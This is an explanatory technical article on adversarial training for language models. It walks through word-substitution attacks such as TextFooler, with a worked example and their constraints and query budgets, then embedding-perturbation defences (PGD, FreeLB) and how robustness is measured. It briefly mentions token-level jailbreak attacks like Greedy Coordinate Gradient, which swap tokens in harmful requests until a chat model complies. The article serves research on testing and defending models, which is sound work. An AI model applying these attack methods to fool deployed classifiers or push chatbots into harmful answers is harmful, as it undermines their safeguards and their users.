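# Token-level adversarial training for language models: methods, benchmarks and the evidence for robustness

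## What token-level adversarial training is

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model more resistant to manipulated inputs. The developer alters training examples in whatever way most increases the model's error, then trains the model to give the right answer on the altered versions. In token-level adversarial training, the developer alters single words or pieces of words, or the numbers the model uses to represent them. Adversarial training comes from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Since 2016 researchers have adapted it to language models, first to text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews, and later to the generative models behind chatbots.

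### Tokens, embeddings and adversarial examples

Software splits a text into tokens before a language model processes it. Each token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model has an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers learned in training, and all later computation starts from these vectors. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) used 256 numbers per word in a classifier of film reviews. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, even when their meanings differ. In one of the paper's models, "bad" was among the nearest neighbours of "good" because both adjectives go with the same nouns.

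An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err without changing the correct answer. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) includes several made from film reviews. The classifier correctly labelled "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable" as negative, but switched to positive when "terrific" replaced "good", although a human reader would still see the sentence as criticism. Changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" does not create an adversarial example, because the correct label changes too.

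To preserve meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed swaps only between words with the same part of speech and very similar embeddings, and they left very common function words unchanged. With one or two swaps per sentence, they found adversarial examples for only 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. Attackers who can change more words succeed far more often.

### The min-max objective

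Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average loss small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this objective. Their formula, which later work on text took over with small changes, is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

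Here $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from the data $D$; $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $L$ is the loss, $\delta$ is an alteration, and $S$ is the set of alterations the attacker may make. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted alteration of each example that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses the parameters that make the average of these losses over the data as small as possible. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of examples, the developer holds the parameters fixed while searching for alterations that give a high loss, then updates the parameters on the altered batch as in normal training.

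The formula is attractive because a low worst-case loss on an example guarantees that no alteration in $S$ can fool the model on that example. The guarantee doesn't cover alterations outside $S$, and it depends on how well the search finds the worst alteration within $S$. A weak search can miss it and so underestimate the worst-case loss.

For images, both conditions are fairly easy to meet. Mądry and colleagues let every pixel change by no more than a small fixed amount, so $S$ is a small box around the picture. They searched it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest and returns to the box if the step has left it. In one experiment they restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that an attacker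 who relies on gradients would struggle to find a worse alteration, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

### Why the inner maximisation is hard for text

A word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can, because there is nothing a person could type partway between "good" and "terrific". Text classifiers of the period represented each word as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the word's position in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. Miyato and colleagues pointed out that these vectors don't allow infinitesimal changes. The gradient still gives a direction that would increase the loss, but a small step in that direction will almost never land on another word.

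An attacker can instead try out real replacements, and then the difficulty is their number. If a text has $N$ words and each has $M$ possible substitutes, Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, count

$$(M+1)^N - 1$$

altered versions, since every word may stay or give way to any of its substitutes, and the one combination in which nothing changes does not count. A film-review snippet of 20 words with eight substitutes for each has about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ versions. Full reviews are much longer. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, worked with IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, and found a median of $10^{31}$ possible versions per review and a maximum of $10^{271}$. They reached these figures under fairly strict rules, too: at most eight neighbours per word, all within a set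 distance, and none that made the text much less plausible to a language model.

This space is too large to enumerate, so attackers use shortcuts, which are still slow. TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution attack, first deletes each word in turn to see how far the model's confidence drops, which takes one run of the model per word. It then tries substitutes, starting with the most influential words. Yoo and Qi timed it at 17,268 seconds for 1,000 IMDB reviews, or about 17 seconds each. At that rate, one pass over their 20,000 training reviews would take four days, and adversarial training needs new examples as the model's parameters change.

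Another problem is how to define $S$ for text. For images, a small box is a reasonable stand-in for "looks the same to a person", but text has no equally simple measure. Many authors settle for a synonym set, the list of words that may replace a given word. A common method, still used in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), is to take the nearest words within a certain distance in an embedding space. But whether a substitute preserves the meaning depends on the sentence around it, and in *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) doubted that anyone could reliably construct label-preserving replacements without human judges.

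Researchers have found three ways around these obstacles:

- **Edit real words.** Yoo and Qi, among others, run a cheaper and more approximate search over substitutions and train on the texts that come out of it.
- **Perturb token embeddings.** Miyato and colleagues leave the words as they are and add to their embeddings a small vector, whose size a norm bound limits.
- **Search the region spanned by a word's synonyms.** Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, and *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) look for the worst point among all weighted averages of the synonyms' embeddings, a region known as their convex hull.

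Each solution has a drawback. Edited texts are inputs that an attacker could really send, but searching for them still takes a lot of computation and covers a tiny part of the space. Embedding perturbations allow the fast gradient-based search that works for images, but the model then trains on vectors that correspond to no word. The convex hull also allows gradient-based search, and it is the smallest convex region that contains every listed synonym. Dong and colleagues argue that the alternatives fit worse because a ball around the original word can miss some synonyms, and a box large enough to hold them all includes a lot of irrelevant space. However, their method requires the defender to fix the synonym sets in advance. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, object that defenders in practice do not know which substitutes an attacker will use.

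### Uses of the term "token-level"

Papers use the term "token-level" in different senses. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, survey attacks that replace, insert, delete or reorder actual tokens, which is the older and more literal sense. Li and Qiu (2021), in *TAVAT*, use "token-level perturbation" to mean a vector added to one token's embedding, with its own limit rather than a single limit for the whole sentence. Wang and Lin use the term more loosely for all methods that perturb embeddings, including those with a sentence-wide limit.

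In work on generative models, "token-level" describes a class of attacks. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, distinguish token-level attacks, which add or swap individual tokens in a harmful request until the model complies, from prompt-level attacks, which rewrite the whole request. This sense is related to the older one. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) groups HotFlip with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 attack on chat models, because both use gradients to choose replacement tokens.

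The ambiguity can mislead because "token-level" may describe both a defence that trains on shifted embeddings and the attack used to evaluate it, which swaps words. A defence that works against one kind of alteration does not automatically work against the other.

### Two aims: accuracy and resistance

Papers on adversarial training for text also mix two aims, making a model resist attack and making it more accurate on unaltered inputs. The second aim rests on the theory that a model has learned something more general if its answers stay stable when its inputs change slightly.

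Miyato and colleagues' stated aim was to improve accuracy. They offered their method purely as regularisation, meaning a way to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, because an attacker presumably cannot reach a model's embedding layer and the perturbed vectors match no words. On IMDB, a variant that also learns from unlabelled reviews cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random noise of comparable size helped less than any of the adversarial variants, so the gain came from the direction of the perturbations.

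FreeLB and TAVAT, two later algorithms that perturb embeddings, belong to the same line of work. Zhu and colleagues say they study generalisation rather than security. Their main result is that FreeLB raises the score of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. Li and Qiu report 80.9 for TAVAT from the same starting point. These gains were notable because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on images; Zhu and colleagues cite drops in clean accuracy of up to 10% on one standard image collection and 15% on another. They measured robustness only by how far the loss could rise within a small distance of the original embeddings, and did not test the model against attacks that change the words.

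An early experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues on a character-level news classifier shows that accuracy on clean text can be a poor guide to robustness against attack. Without adversarial training, the classifier mislabelled 8.27% of clean texts, and their attack succeeded 98% of the time. Training on perturbed embeddings, following Miyato and colleagues, reduced the clean error slightly, to 8.03%, and the attack's success rate to 87%. Training on real character edits reduced the clean error further, to 7.65%, but the attack still succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the real edits, since the test used a stronger version of the attack that had generated them.

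### Measuring robustness

Evaluations of text classifiers rest on three figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that it still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to alter them; an input that it got wrong from the start counts as wrong here as well. The attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled inputs that the attack turns into errors, and it follows from the other two:

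$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

In a typical case, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021, *Searching for an Effective Defender*) trained BERT without any defence to sort news articles into four topics. Its clean accuracy was 94.5%. They then attacked it with TextFooler, allowing changes to at most 30% of the words in a text, and accuracy fell to 19.1%. The attack's success rate was therefore (94.5 − 19.1) / 94.5, or about 80%.

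Li and colleagues' table gives an attack success rate of 79.6%, while the formula gives 79.8%. The rates differ slightly because Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but ran the attack on 1,000 randomly chosen texts. The model must have labelled about 936 of those 1,000 correctly before the attack, and 191 of these survived it. Written definitions of the rate tend to leave unclear whether texts that the model already mislabels count as attempts. Li and colleagues divide successful attacks by "all texts attempted", and their numbers fit only if mislabelled texts are excluded. If all 1,000 texts counted, the rate would be about 75%.

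Accuracy under attack and the attack success rate are best read together, because a poor classifier can appear robust on the success rate alone. Suppose two models both keep 40% accuracy under attack, one from a clean accuracy of 95% and the other from 80%. The success rates are 58% and 50%, so the model that is less accurate on ordinary text appears more robust. Both measures also depend on the attack. The undefended BERT that kept 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler kept 27.2% under BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to propose the substitutes. For generative models, which have no single correct label to preserve, the attack success rate is instead the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

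## Choosing the attack: strength, limits and validity

Accuracy under attack depends on the attack, so the figure means little unless the reader knows how the attack worked and what limits it had to respect. Most tests of text classifiers use attacks that replace words one at a time. These attacks differ mainly in where they find replacement words and how strictly they filter them. Stricter filtering alone can cut the success rate against an undefended model from above 90% to below 10%.

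### How a word-substitution attack proceeds

TextFooler is the usual example. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for a black-box setting, where the attacker cannot see the model's parameters or gradients but can submit texts and read the predicted label and confidence scores.

The attack first ranks the words by how much each one's deletion lowers the model's confidence in the correct label:

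$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

Here $X$ is the text, $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word $w$, and $F_Y$ is the model's confidence in the correct label $Y$. If deleting $w$ changes the predicted label, the attack also adds the rise in confidence for the new label, which ranks $w$ higher. It then discards stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

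Next it goes through the remaining words, most important first, and does the following for each:

1. It lists up to 50 of the nearest words in an embedding space that its makers adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
2. It removes candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the new version with the old one, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. If the two vectors are too far apart, the candidate goes.
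4. It runs the model on the versions that are left. If any of them changes the label, the attack picks the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

The search is greedy, which means that it takes the best option at each word and never goes back to revise an earlier choice.

TextFooler's ranking and filter both matter. On the Movie Review collection of snippets of about 20 words, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Without the sentence filter, TextFooler cut accuracy to 6.2%, but the texts got worse. In "like a south of the border melrose place", the filtered attack replaced "place" with "spot", while the unfiltered one replaced it with "mise".

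### A worked example

Suppose a classifier reads "this gripping story has superb acting" and is 96% confident that it is positive. All the scores in this example are invented. The deletions give:

| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| this | 96% | 0.00 |
| gripping | 81% | 0.15 |
| story | 94% | 0.02 |
| has | 95% | 0.01 |
| superb | 64% | 0.32 |
| acting | 93% | 0.03 |

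"This" and "has" are stop words, so the attack skips them and starts with "superb". The part-of-speech filter removes "splendidly", leaving three candidates. Confidence in "positive" is 95% with "wonderful", 90% with "magnificent" and 66% with "super". None changes the label, so the attack keeps "super" and moves on to "gripping".

Here the confidence is 61% with "exciting", 45% with "absorbing" and 22% with "clutching". With only two labels, anything below 50% changes the prediction, so both "absorbing" and "clutching" succeed. "Clutching" lowers the confidence more, but the attack chooses "absorbing" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original. The classifier now labels "this absorbing story has super acting" as negative, with 55% confidence, although any reader would take it as praise.

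The attack ran the model 13 times: once on the original, six times for the deletions and six times for the candidates. It changed two of the six words.

Some real attacks need only one word to be swapped. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a BERT classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", it labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

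### Other attacks in common use

TextAttack is an open-source Python library that Morris and colleagues built because each attack had its own code and researchers could not compare them fairly. It splits every attack into four parts: a goal, such as any wrong label; a transformation, which produces candidates; constraints, which filter them; and a search method. Five of its attacks appear often in tests of defences besides TextFooler. All five use a greedy search over ranked words, and they differ in the other parts:

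- PWWS takes candidates from WordNet, a hand-made database of synonyms, and ranks words partly by how much their best replacement lowers the model's confidence.
- TextBugger mixes whole-word replacements with small misspellings, such as a missing letter or two letters in the wrong order.
- BERT-Attack uses BERT's own predictions of which words fit the context, including words assembled from several subword pieces.
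- BAE also uses BERT's predictions but filters them by part of speech and by a stricter similarity test, and some variants insert new words as well.
- DeepWordBug relies on misspellings alone and limits the number of characters it may edit.

### Four settings that fix an attack's strength

Researchers testing defences used to run these attacks under very different settings, so their results were hard to compare. Li and colleagues therefore fixed four limits for every attack in their 2021 benchmark.

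**Size of the synonym set.** The attacker may try at most 50 replacements per word. Li and colleagues chose this limit by running five attacks on BERT with increasing numbers of candidates on AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics. Accuracy under attack kept falling until about 50 candidates and then hardly changed. They avoided a larger set because words further down the list are less likely to be real synonyms.

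**Share of words changed.** The same procedure gave a limit of 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB. The articles average 44 words and the film reviews 208, so the attacker may change about 13 words in a typical article and 21 in a typical review. These limits are fairly generous, since TextFooler changed an average of 22.0% of the words on AG News and 6.1% on IMDB when Jin and colleagues tested it on BERT without a limit. They can still block attacks on very short texts. A 30% limit allows only one change in the six-word example above, so that attack would have failed.

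**Minimum sentence similarity.** Li and colleagues took their threshold of 0.84 from TextFooler without testing alternatives. A comment in the source code of TextAttack explains the odd number. TextFooler's original code subtracts the angle between the two sentence vectors, in radians, from 1 and requires a result of at least 0.5. It omits a division by π that would put the score on a scale from 0 to 1. With the division restored, the same rule becomes

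$$1 - \frac{0.5}{\pi} \approx 0.841$$

The threshold therefore allows the same maximum angle as the original 0.5, about 29 degrees, although it looks stricter. According to the same comments, TextFooler's code accepts replacement words with a similarity to the original word as low as 0.5, although Jin and colleagues give a minimum of 0.7 in their paper.

The sentence check is even weaker in TextAttack's version. It compares each new text with the text just before the latest swap, so small shifts in meaning can add up over several swaps. It also covers only a window of 15 words and skips shorter texts, so it would not have applied to the six-word example.

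The attacker's query budget is 50 times the number of words in the text, or about 2,200 queries for an average AG News article and 10,400 for an IMDB review. A greedy attack tries at most 50 candidates at each position, so the budget hardly restricts it. Against undefended BERT, TextFooler needed 317 queries per article and 488 per review.

The query budget does matter for attacks that evolve a population of altered texts. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues compared attacks on 170 IMDB reviews. Successful rewrites that kept the sentiment took TextFooler 515 queries on average, a genetic algorithm 3,558, and SememePSO, which uses particle swarm optimisation, about 141,000. Li and colleagues left out population-based attacks because preliminary runs were slow and did poorly within the budget.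 They also considered unlimited queries unfair to defenders, since almost no model stays accurate against them.

TextAttack's default recipes are less uniform:

| Setting | Li and colleagues | TextFooler default | BERT-Attack default | BAE default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per word | 50 | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Share of words changed | 30% or 10% | no limit | 40% | no limit |
| Minimum sentence similarity | 0.84 | 0.84 (angular) | 0.2 (cosine) | 0.936 (cosine) |
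| Query budget | 50 × text length | none | none | none |

The similarity scores are on different scales, but each corresponds to a maximum angle between the sentence vectors: about 29 degrees for TextFooler, 78 for BERT-Attack and 21 for BAE. At 78 degrees the check rejects very little. Li and colleagues' limits are close to TextFooler's defaults but far stricter than BERT-Attack's. This may be one reason BERT-Attack was the weakest of their three main attacks on AG News.

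An attack's name is therefore a poor guide to its strength. Morris and colleagues ran their own versions of TextFooler and BAE against BERT models. TextFooler succeeded on 100% of IMDB reviews, compared with 85.0% in its original paper, and BAE succeeded on 61.5% of Movie Review snippets, compared with 48.3%. The models and samples also differed, so the settings explain only part of the gap. Still, a paper that reports "accuracy under TextFooler" without stating the four limits leaves out much of what determined the result.

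### Whether the altered texts still deserve their label

Li and colleagues chose the synonym limit and the word limit based on the attacks' strength, without asking readers whether the resulting texts kept their meaning. Nothing in an attack verifies that the correct answer is still the same. The filters are only a rough substitute for a reader's judgement.

Early checks were encouraging but small. Jin and colleagues had two human judges label 100 snippets before and after TextFooler altered them, and the labels agreed 92% of the time. The judges also rated the similarity between the original and altered snippets at an average of 0.91 out of 1.

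Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected to similarity ratings because people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. They instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and collected ten answers per text. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of a genetic algorithm 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original.

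Morris and colleagues then used human judgements to set the constraints. They collected ratings of word pairs and raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. With this threshold, they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity, had people rate 100 texts at each level, and chose 0.98, where the judges agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They also rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error. They kept TextFooler's search method unchanged.

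Against BERT, the success rate collapsed:

| Task | TextFooler | With human-set constraints |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review (snippets) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI (the same, on more varied texts) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Tightening TextFooler's constraints lowered its success rate by more than 70 percentage points on every task. The word-similarity threshold had the largest effect. Removing it raised success on the snippets from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar check only to 11.6%. Replacing the greedy search with a genetic algorithm made little difference by comparison, raising success on the snippets from 91.1% to 95.0% under the original constraints and from 10.6% to 12.0% under the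 strict ones.

Morris and colleagues' results do not show that 70 or 80 points of TextFooler's success came from texts with the wrong label, because the study tested whether texts kept their meaning, which is a higher standard than keeping their label. A review can lose some of its sense, or most of its grammar, and still be clearly negative. Strict thresholds also reject good texts along with bad ones, because the similarity scores match human judgement only on average.

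Mozes and colleagues tested directly whether rewrites keep their label, by having judges rate the sentiment of altered IMDB reviews. The judges found that 93% of TextFooler's successful rewrites kept the original sentiment. TextFooler had fooled RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 99.4% of the reviews, so roughly nine in ten reviews had a rewrite that kept the label and still changed the prediction. Under Morris and colleagues' stricter standard, the share for BERT was 13.9%. The two studies used different models and judges, but much of the gap probably arises because a rewrite can keep the label even if it changes the meaning.

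In the same study, 43 people attacked the model by hand, changing one word at a time and seeing its output after each change. They made it misclassify 48.8% of the reviews, but only 58% of those successful attacks kept the sentiment. Valid word substitutions are evidently hard for people to find too, although successful attacks took just 10.9 queries on average.

The largest study of the question is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023). They showed 378 people original and altered reviews from three sentiment collections. The altered reviews came from nine attacks, and all had fooled a smaller version of BERT. Participants correctly labelled 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered reviews. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the damage than the 28% of altered reviews they mislabelled, because they also mislabelled 11% of the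 originals.

The average hides large differences between attacks:

| Attack | Altered texts that people labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| *Unaltered originals* | *88.78%* |

TextFooler's texts did not differ significantly from the originals. BAE's were barely better than chance with two labels, probably because BERT predicts words that fit the context, and "superb" and "dreadful" fit most of the same gaps in a film review. An embedding space that separates antonyms partly prevents such swaps. Mozes and colleagues found a much better figure for BAE, 82%, perhaps because one bad swap matters less in the full-length reviews they used than in Dyrmishi and colleagues' texts of at most 50 words.

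Their results also cast doubt on one of the four limits, the cap on the share of changed words. The number of words changed had no measurable effect on whether people chose the correct label. Changing more words did make texts less clear and more suspicious, and overall participants judged 60% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21% of the originals. The cap may therefore make a text look more natural without making its label more reliable.

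### What this implies for a defence's score

A robustness test counts every changed prediction as a mistake. If the attack has turned praise into criticism, however, the model is right to change its answer, and the test penalises it for reading correctly. The size of this effect has an upper limit. Let $C$ be the clean accuracy, $A$ the accuracy under attack, and $v$ the share of successful altered texts that still deserve their label. The corrected accuracy is then at most

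$$A + (1 - v)(C - A)$$

A classifier with 94% clean accuracy might score 30% under attack. Dividing Dyrmishi and colleagues' figure for altered texts by their figure for originals gives a $v$ of about 0.81 across all nine attacks, so the corrected score is at most 42%. The upper limit is 32% with TextFooler's $v$ of 0.97 and 54% with BAE's 0.62. The true score may be lower in each case, because an attack stops at its first success, and if that text was invalid, the attack might have found a valid one by continuing to search.

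The error can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose an attack changes "riveting" to "baffling" and the defended model still answers "positive". This counts as robustness in the test, although the model may have learned to give less weight to words that matter. Part of a gain in accuracy under attack can come from such insensitivity, particularly with attacks like BAE that often change the meaning. This is less of a concern for gains against TextFooler, at least for sentiment. The risk may be greater on other tasks. Jin and colleagues give the example of replacing "kid" with "girl", which is harmless in a film review but can change whether one sentence follows from another.

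### The case for loose constraints

Strict, human-checked constraints give a more realistic picture of an attacker who needs natural text, such as someone writing a phishing email or a fake news story. Morris and colleagues mention other attackers who don't need it, such as people who share pirated documents with readers who know the text has been altered and don't mind. Dyrmishi and colleagues also argue that the right criteria depend on the threat, and they make an exception for systems that involve no people. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) think that developers working in finance, law and medicine may prefer the hardest available test even if its texts are unrealistic (*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*).

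A model that withstands a thorough search under loose constraints will also withstand one under strict constraints, because loose constraints permit every text that strict ones do. The reverse does not follow, since a search under strict constraints leaves the texts they exclude untested. Greedy searches are not thorough, so the first inference holds only approximately in practice.

Strict tests also make it hard to compare defences. Under Morris and colleagues' constraints, BERT with no defence resisted between 85% and 95% of the attacks. A perfect defence could improve on that by only 5 to 15 percentage points, and a modest improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance. Developers have good reason to report results under both loose and strict settings, because loose settings leave more room to compare defences and strict settings give a better estimate of how often natural-looking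 attacks would succeed.

### The age of the standard attacks

In 2026, most of the attacks in the standard toolkits still dated from 2021 or earlier. In July of that year, the attacks on classifiers in TextAttack's documentation were largely methods from 2017 to 2021, including HotFlip, PWWS, TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack. Among newer attacks, Singh and colleagues list SemAttack, TextHoaxer and TextHacker from 2022 and ATGSL from 2023. TextHoaxer and TextHacker need only the predicted label, so they are useful against defences whose confidence scores mislead an attacker.

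Researchers still use the older attacks. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, used TextFooler and BERT-Attack and reported a 0% success rate against RoBERTa, but from only seven attempts. An attack that succeeds 35% of the time would fail seven times in a row in about one case out of twenty, so the test can't rule out substantial vulnerability.

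Singh and colleagues compared their new genetic attack, GAversary, only with BAE and with A2T, the fast attack that Yoo and Qi designed for training. GAversary drops the part-of-speech and similarity filters. On Movie Review snippets, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE reduced it to 36.5% and A2T to 59.8%. GAversary changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 13.7% for BAE and 12.0% for A2T. It used about 133 queries per text, far below the 1,000 that Li and colleagues' budget would allow for a 20-word snippet, so their reason for leaving out genetic attacks does not apply to GAversary.

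However, TextFooler had already done better in 2019. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on the same collection while changing 16.7% of the words. On AG News, it reduced accuracy to 12.5%, compared with 73.2% for GAversary. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different copies of BERT and different constraints, but a gap of about 60 points on AG News is too large to dismiss. Testing a defence against only the newest attack may therefore miss a stronger, older one.

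## Training on perturbed token embeddings

Searching for word substitutions is too slow to repeat at every training step, so Miyato and colleagues perturb the token embeddings instead. A single gradient calculation gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and their method takes one step of fixed length $\epsilon$ in that direction:

$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s L(\theta, s, y)$$

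Here $s$ is the text's embeddings joined into one vector, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss. The model trains on both the clean embeddings $s$ and the shifted embeddings $s + r$.

Random noise of the same length works less well because a random vector with thousands of coordinates is almost at right angles to the gradient and barely changes the loss. A model could make perturbations of a fixed length harmless by learning very large embeddings, so Miyato and colleagues rescale the embeddings to a standard mean and variance.

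Later methods keep this basic idea but vary the number of steps, the starting point, the limit on the perturbation's length, or when they update the model's parameters.

### Projected gradient descent on embeddings

A single step relies on the gradient at one point, and the gradient may change on the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and recalculates the gradient each time. With $K$ steps on embeddings, the procedure for each batch is:

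1. **Initialise.** Draw a small random perturbation $\delta_0$. Each coordinate is a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, divided by the square root of the number of coordinates.
2. **Take the gradient.** Run the model on the perturbed embeddings $X + \delta_t$ and compute $g(\delta_t)$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation.
3. **Step.** Move the perturbation a distance $\alpha$ in the gradient's direction.
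4. **Project.** If the perturbation is now longer than the norm bound $\epsilon$, shrink it to length $\epsilon$.
5. **Update the model.** After $K$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, train the model's parameters on $X + \delta_K$.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the update formula, which Zhu and colleagues write as:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert \delta \rVert_F \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t) \rVert_F}\right)$$

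$\Pi$ denotes the projection, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A single limit applies to the whole text, so a large shift in one token leaves less room to shift the others.

As a toy example, suppose a text is one word with the two-dimensional embedding (2, 1). The correct label is positive, and the classifier's confidence in that label is $1/(1+e^{-x_1 x_2})$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the embedding's coordinates. Their product is 2, so the confidence is 88%. Let the norm bound be 0.5, the step size 0.3, and the random start (0.10, 0.00).

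At the starting point (2.10, 1.00), the loss rises fastest in the direction (−0.43, −0.90). A step of length 0.3 adds (−0.13, −0.27), which makes the perturbation (−0.03, −0.27). The second step takes it past the bound, and the projection pulls it back:

| Stage | Perturbation | Length | Confidence in "positive" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | (0.00, 0.00) | 0.00 | 88% | 0.13 |
| Random start | (0.10, 0.00) | 0.10 | 89% | 0.12 |
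| After step 1 | (−0.03, −0.27) | 0.27 | 81% | 0.21 |
| Step 2, before projection | (−0.13, −0.55) | 0.57 | 70% | 0.36 |
| Step 2, after projection | (−0.12, −0.49) | 0.50 | 72% | 0.32 |
| Step 3, after projection | (−0.12, −0.48) | 0.50 | 72% | 0.32 |

The third step changes almost nothing because the search has already reached the worst point inside the bound. PGD would now adjust the model's parameters to raise its confidence at (1.88, 0.52), which need not be the embedding of any word.

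PGD is slower than ordinary training because it computes more gradients. Each gradient requires a backward pass through the whole network, starting from the loss. Ordinary training needs one backward pass per batch, while PGD needs $K$ for the search and another for the model update. Yang, Liu and He (2025) report in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* that ten-step PGD took about two hours per epoch (one pass through the training data) for the smaller version of BERT on IMDB, using a single graphics card.

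### FreeLB: using every gradient

A backward pass that computes the gradient for the perturbation can also compute the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. PGD discards the parameter gradients from its search steps. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch" adversarial training, keeps them. At each step it adds the parameter gradient to a running total and moves the perturbation, and after $K$ steps it updates the model once with the average:

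$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\, y\big)$$

where $\tau$ is the learning rate and $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$.

In the toy example with three steps, PGD trains only on the final point. FreeLB trains on the random start and on the points after steps 1 and 2, where the losses are 0.12, 0.21 and 0.32. It needs three backward passes instead of PGD's four, so it saves a modest amount of time, but training still takes about three times as long as usual. The larger benefit is that the search itself produces three training examples from each text, as if the batch were three times bigger.

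The drawback is that the average training example is milder than PGD's, because the early, weaker perturbations are included. Zhu and colleagues expect the benefit of variety to outweigh this. They cite a theoretical result that a learning method whose answers stay the same under $T$ transformations may have a generalisation error up to $\sqrt{T}$ times smaller. For three perturbations, that is a factor of at most 1.7.

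FreeAT, an earlier algorithm from image recognition, also reuses the gradients but updates the model after every step. The search therefore computes each perturbation for parameters that have changed by the time the model trains on it, which Zhu and colleagues call the "stale gradient" problem. FreeLB holds the parameters fixed until the search is over. When Li and Qiu re-ran both algorithms on BERT, FreeLB scored higher on all eight GLUE tasks they tried, by 0.2 to 2 points.

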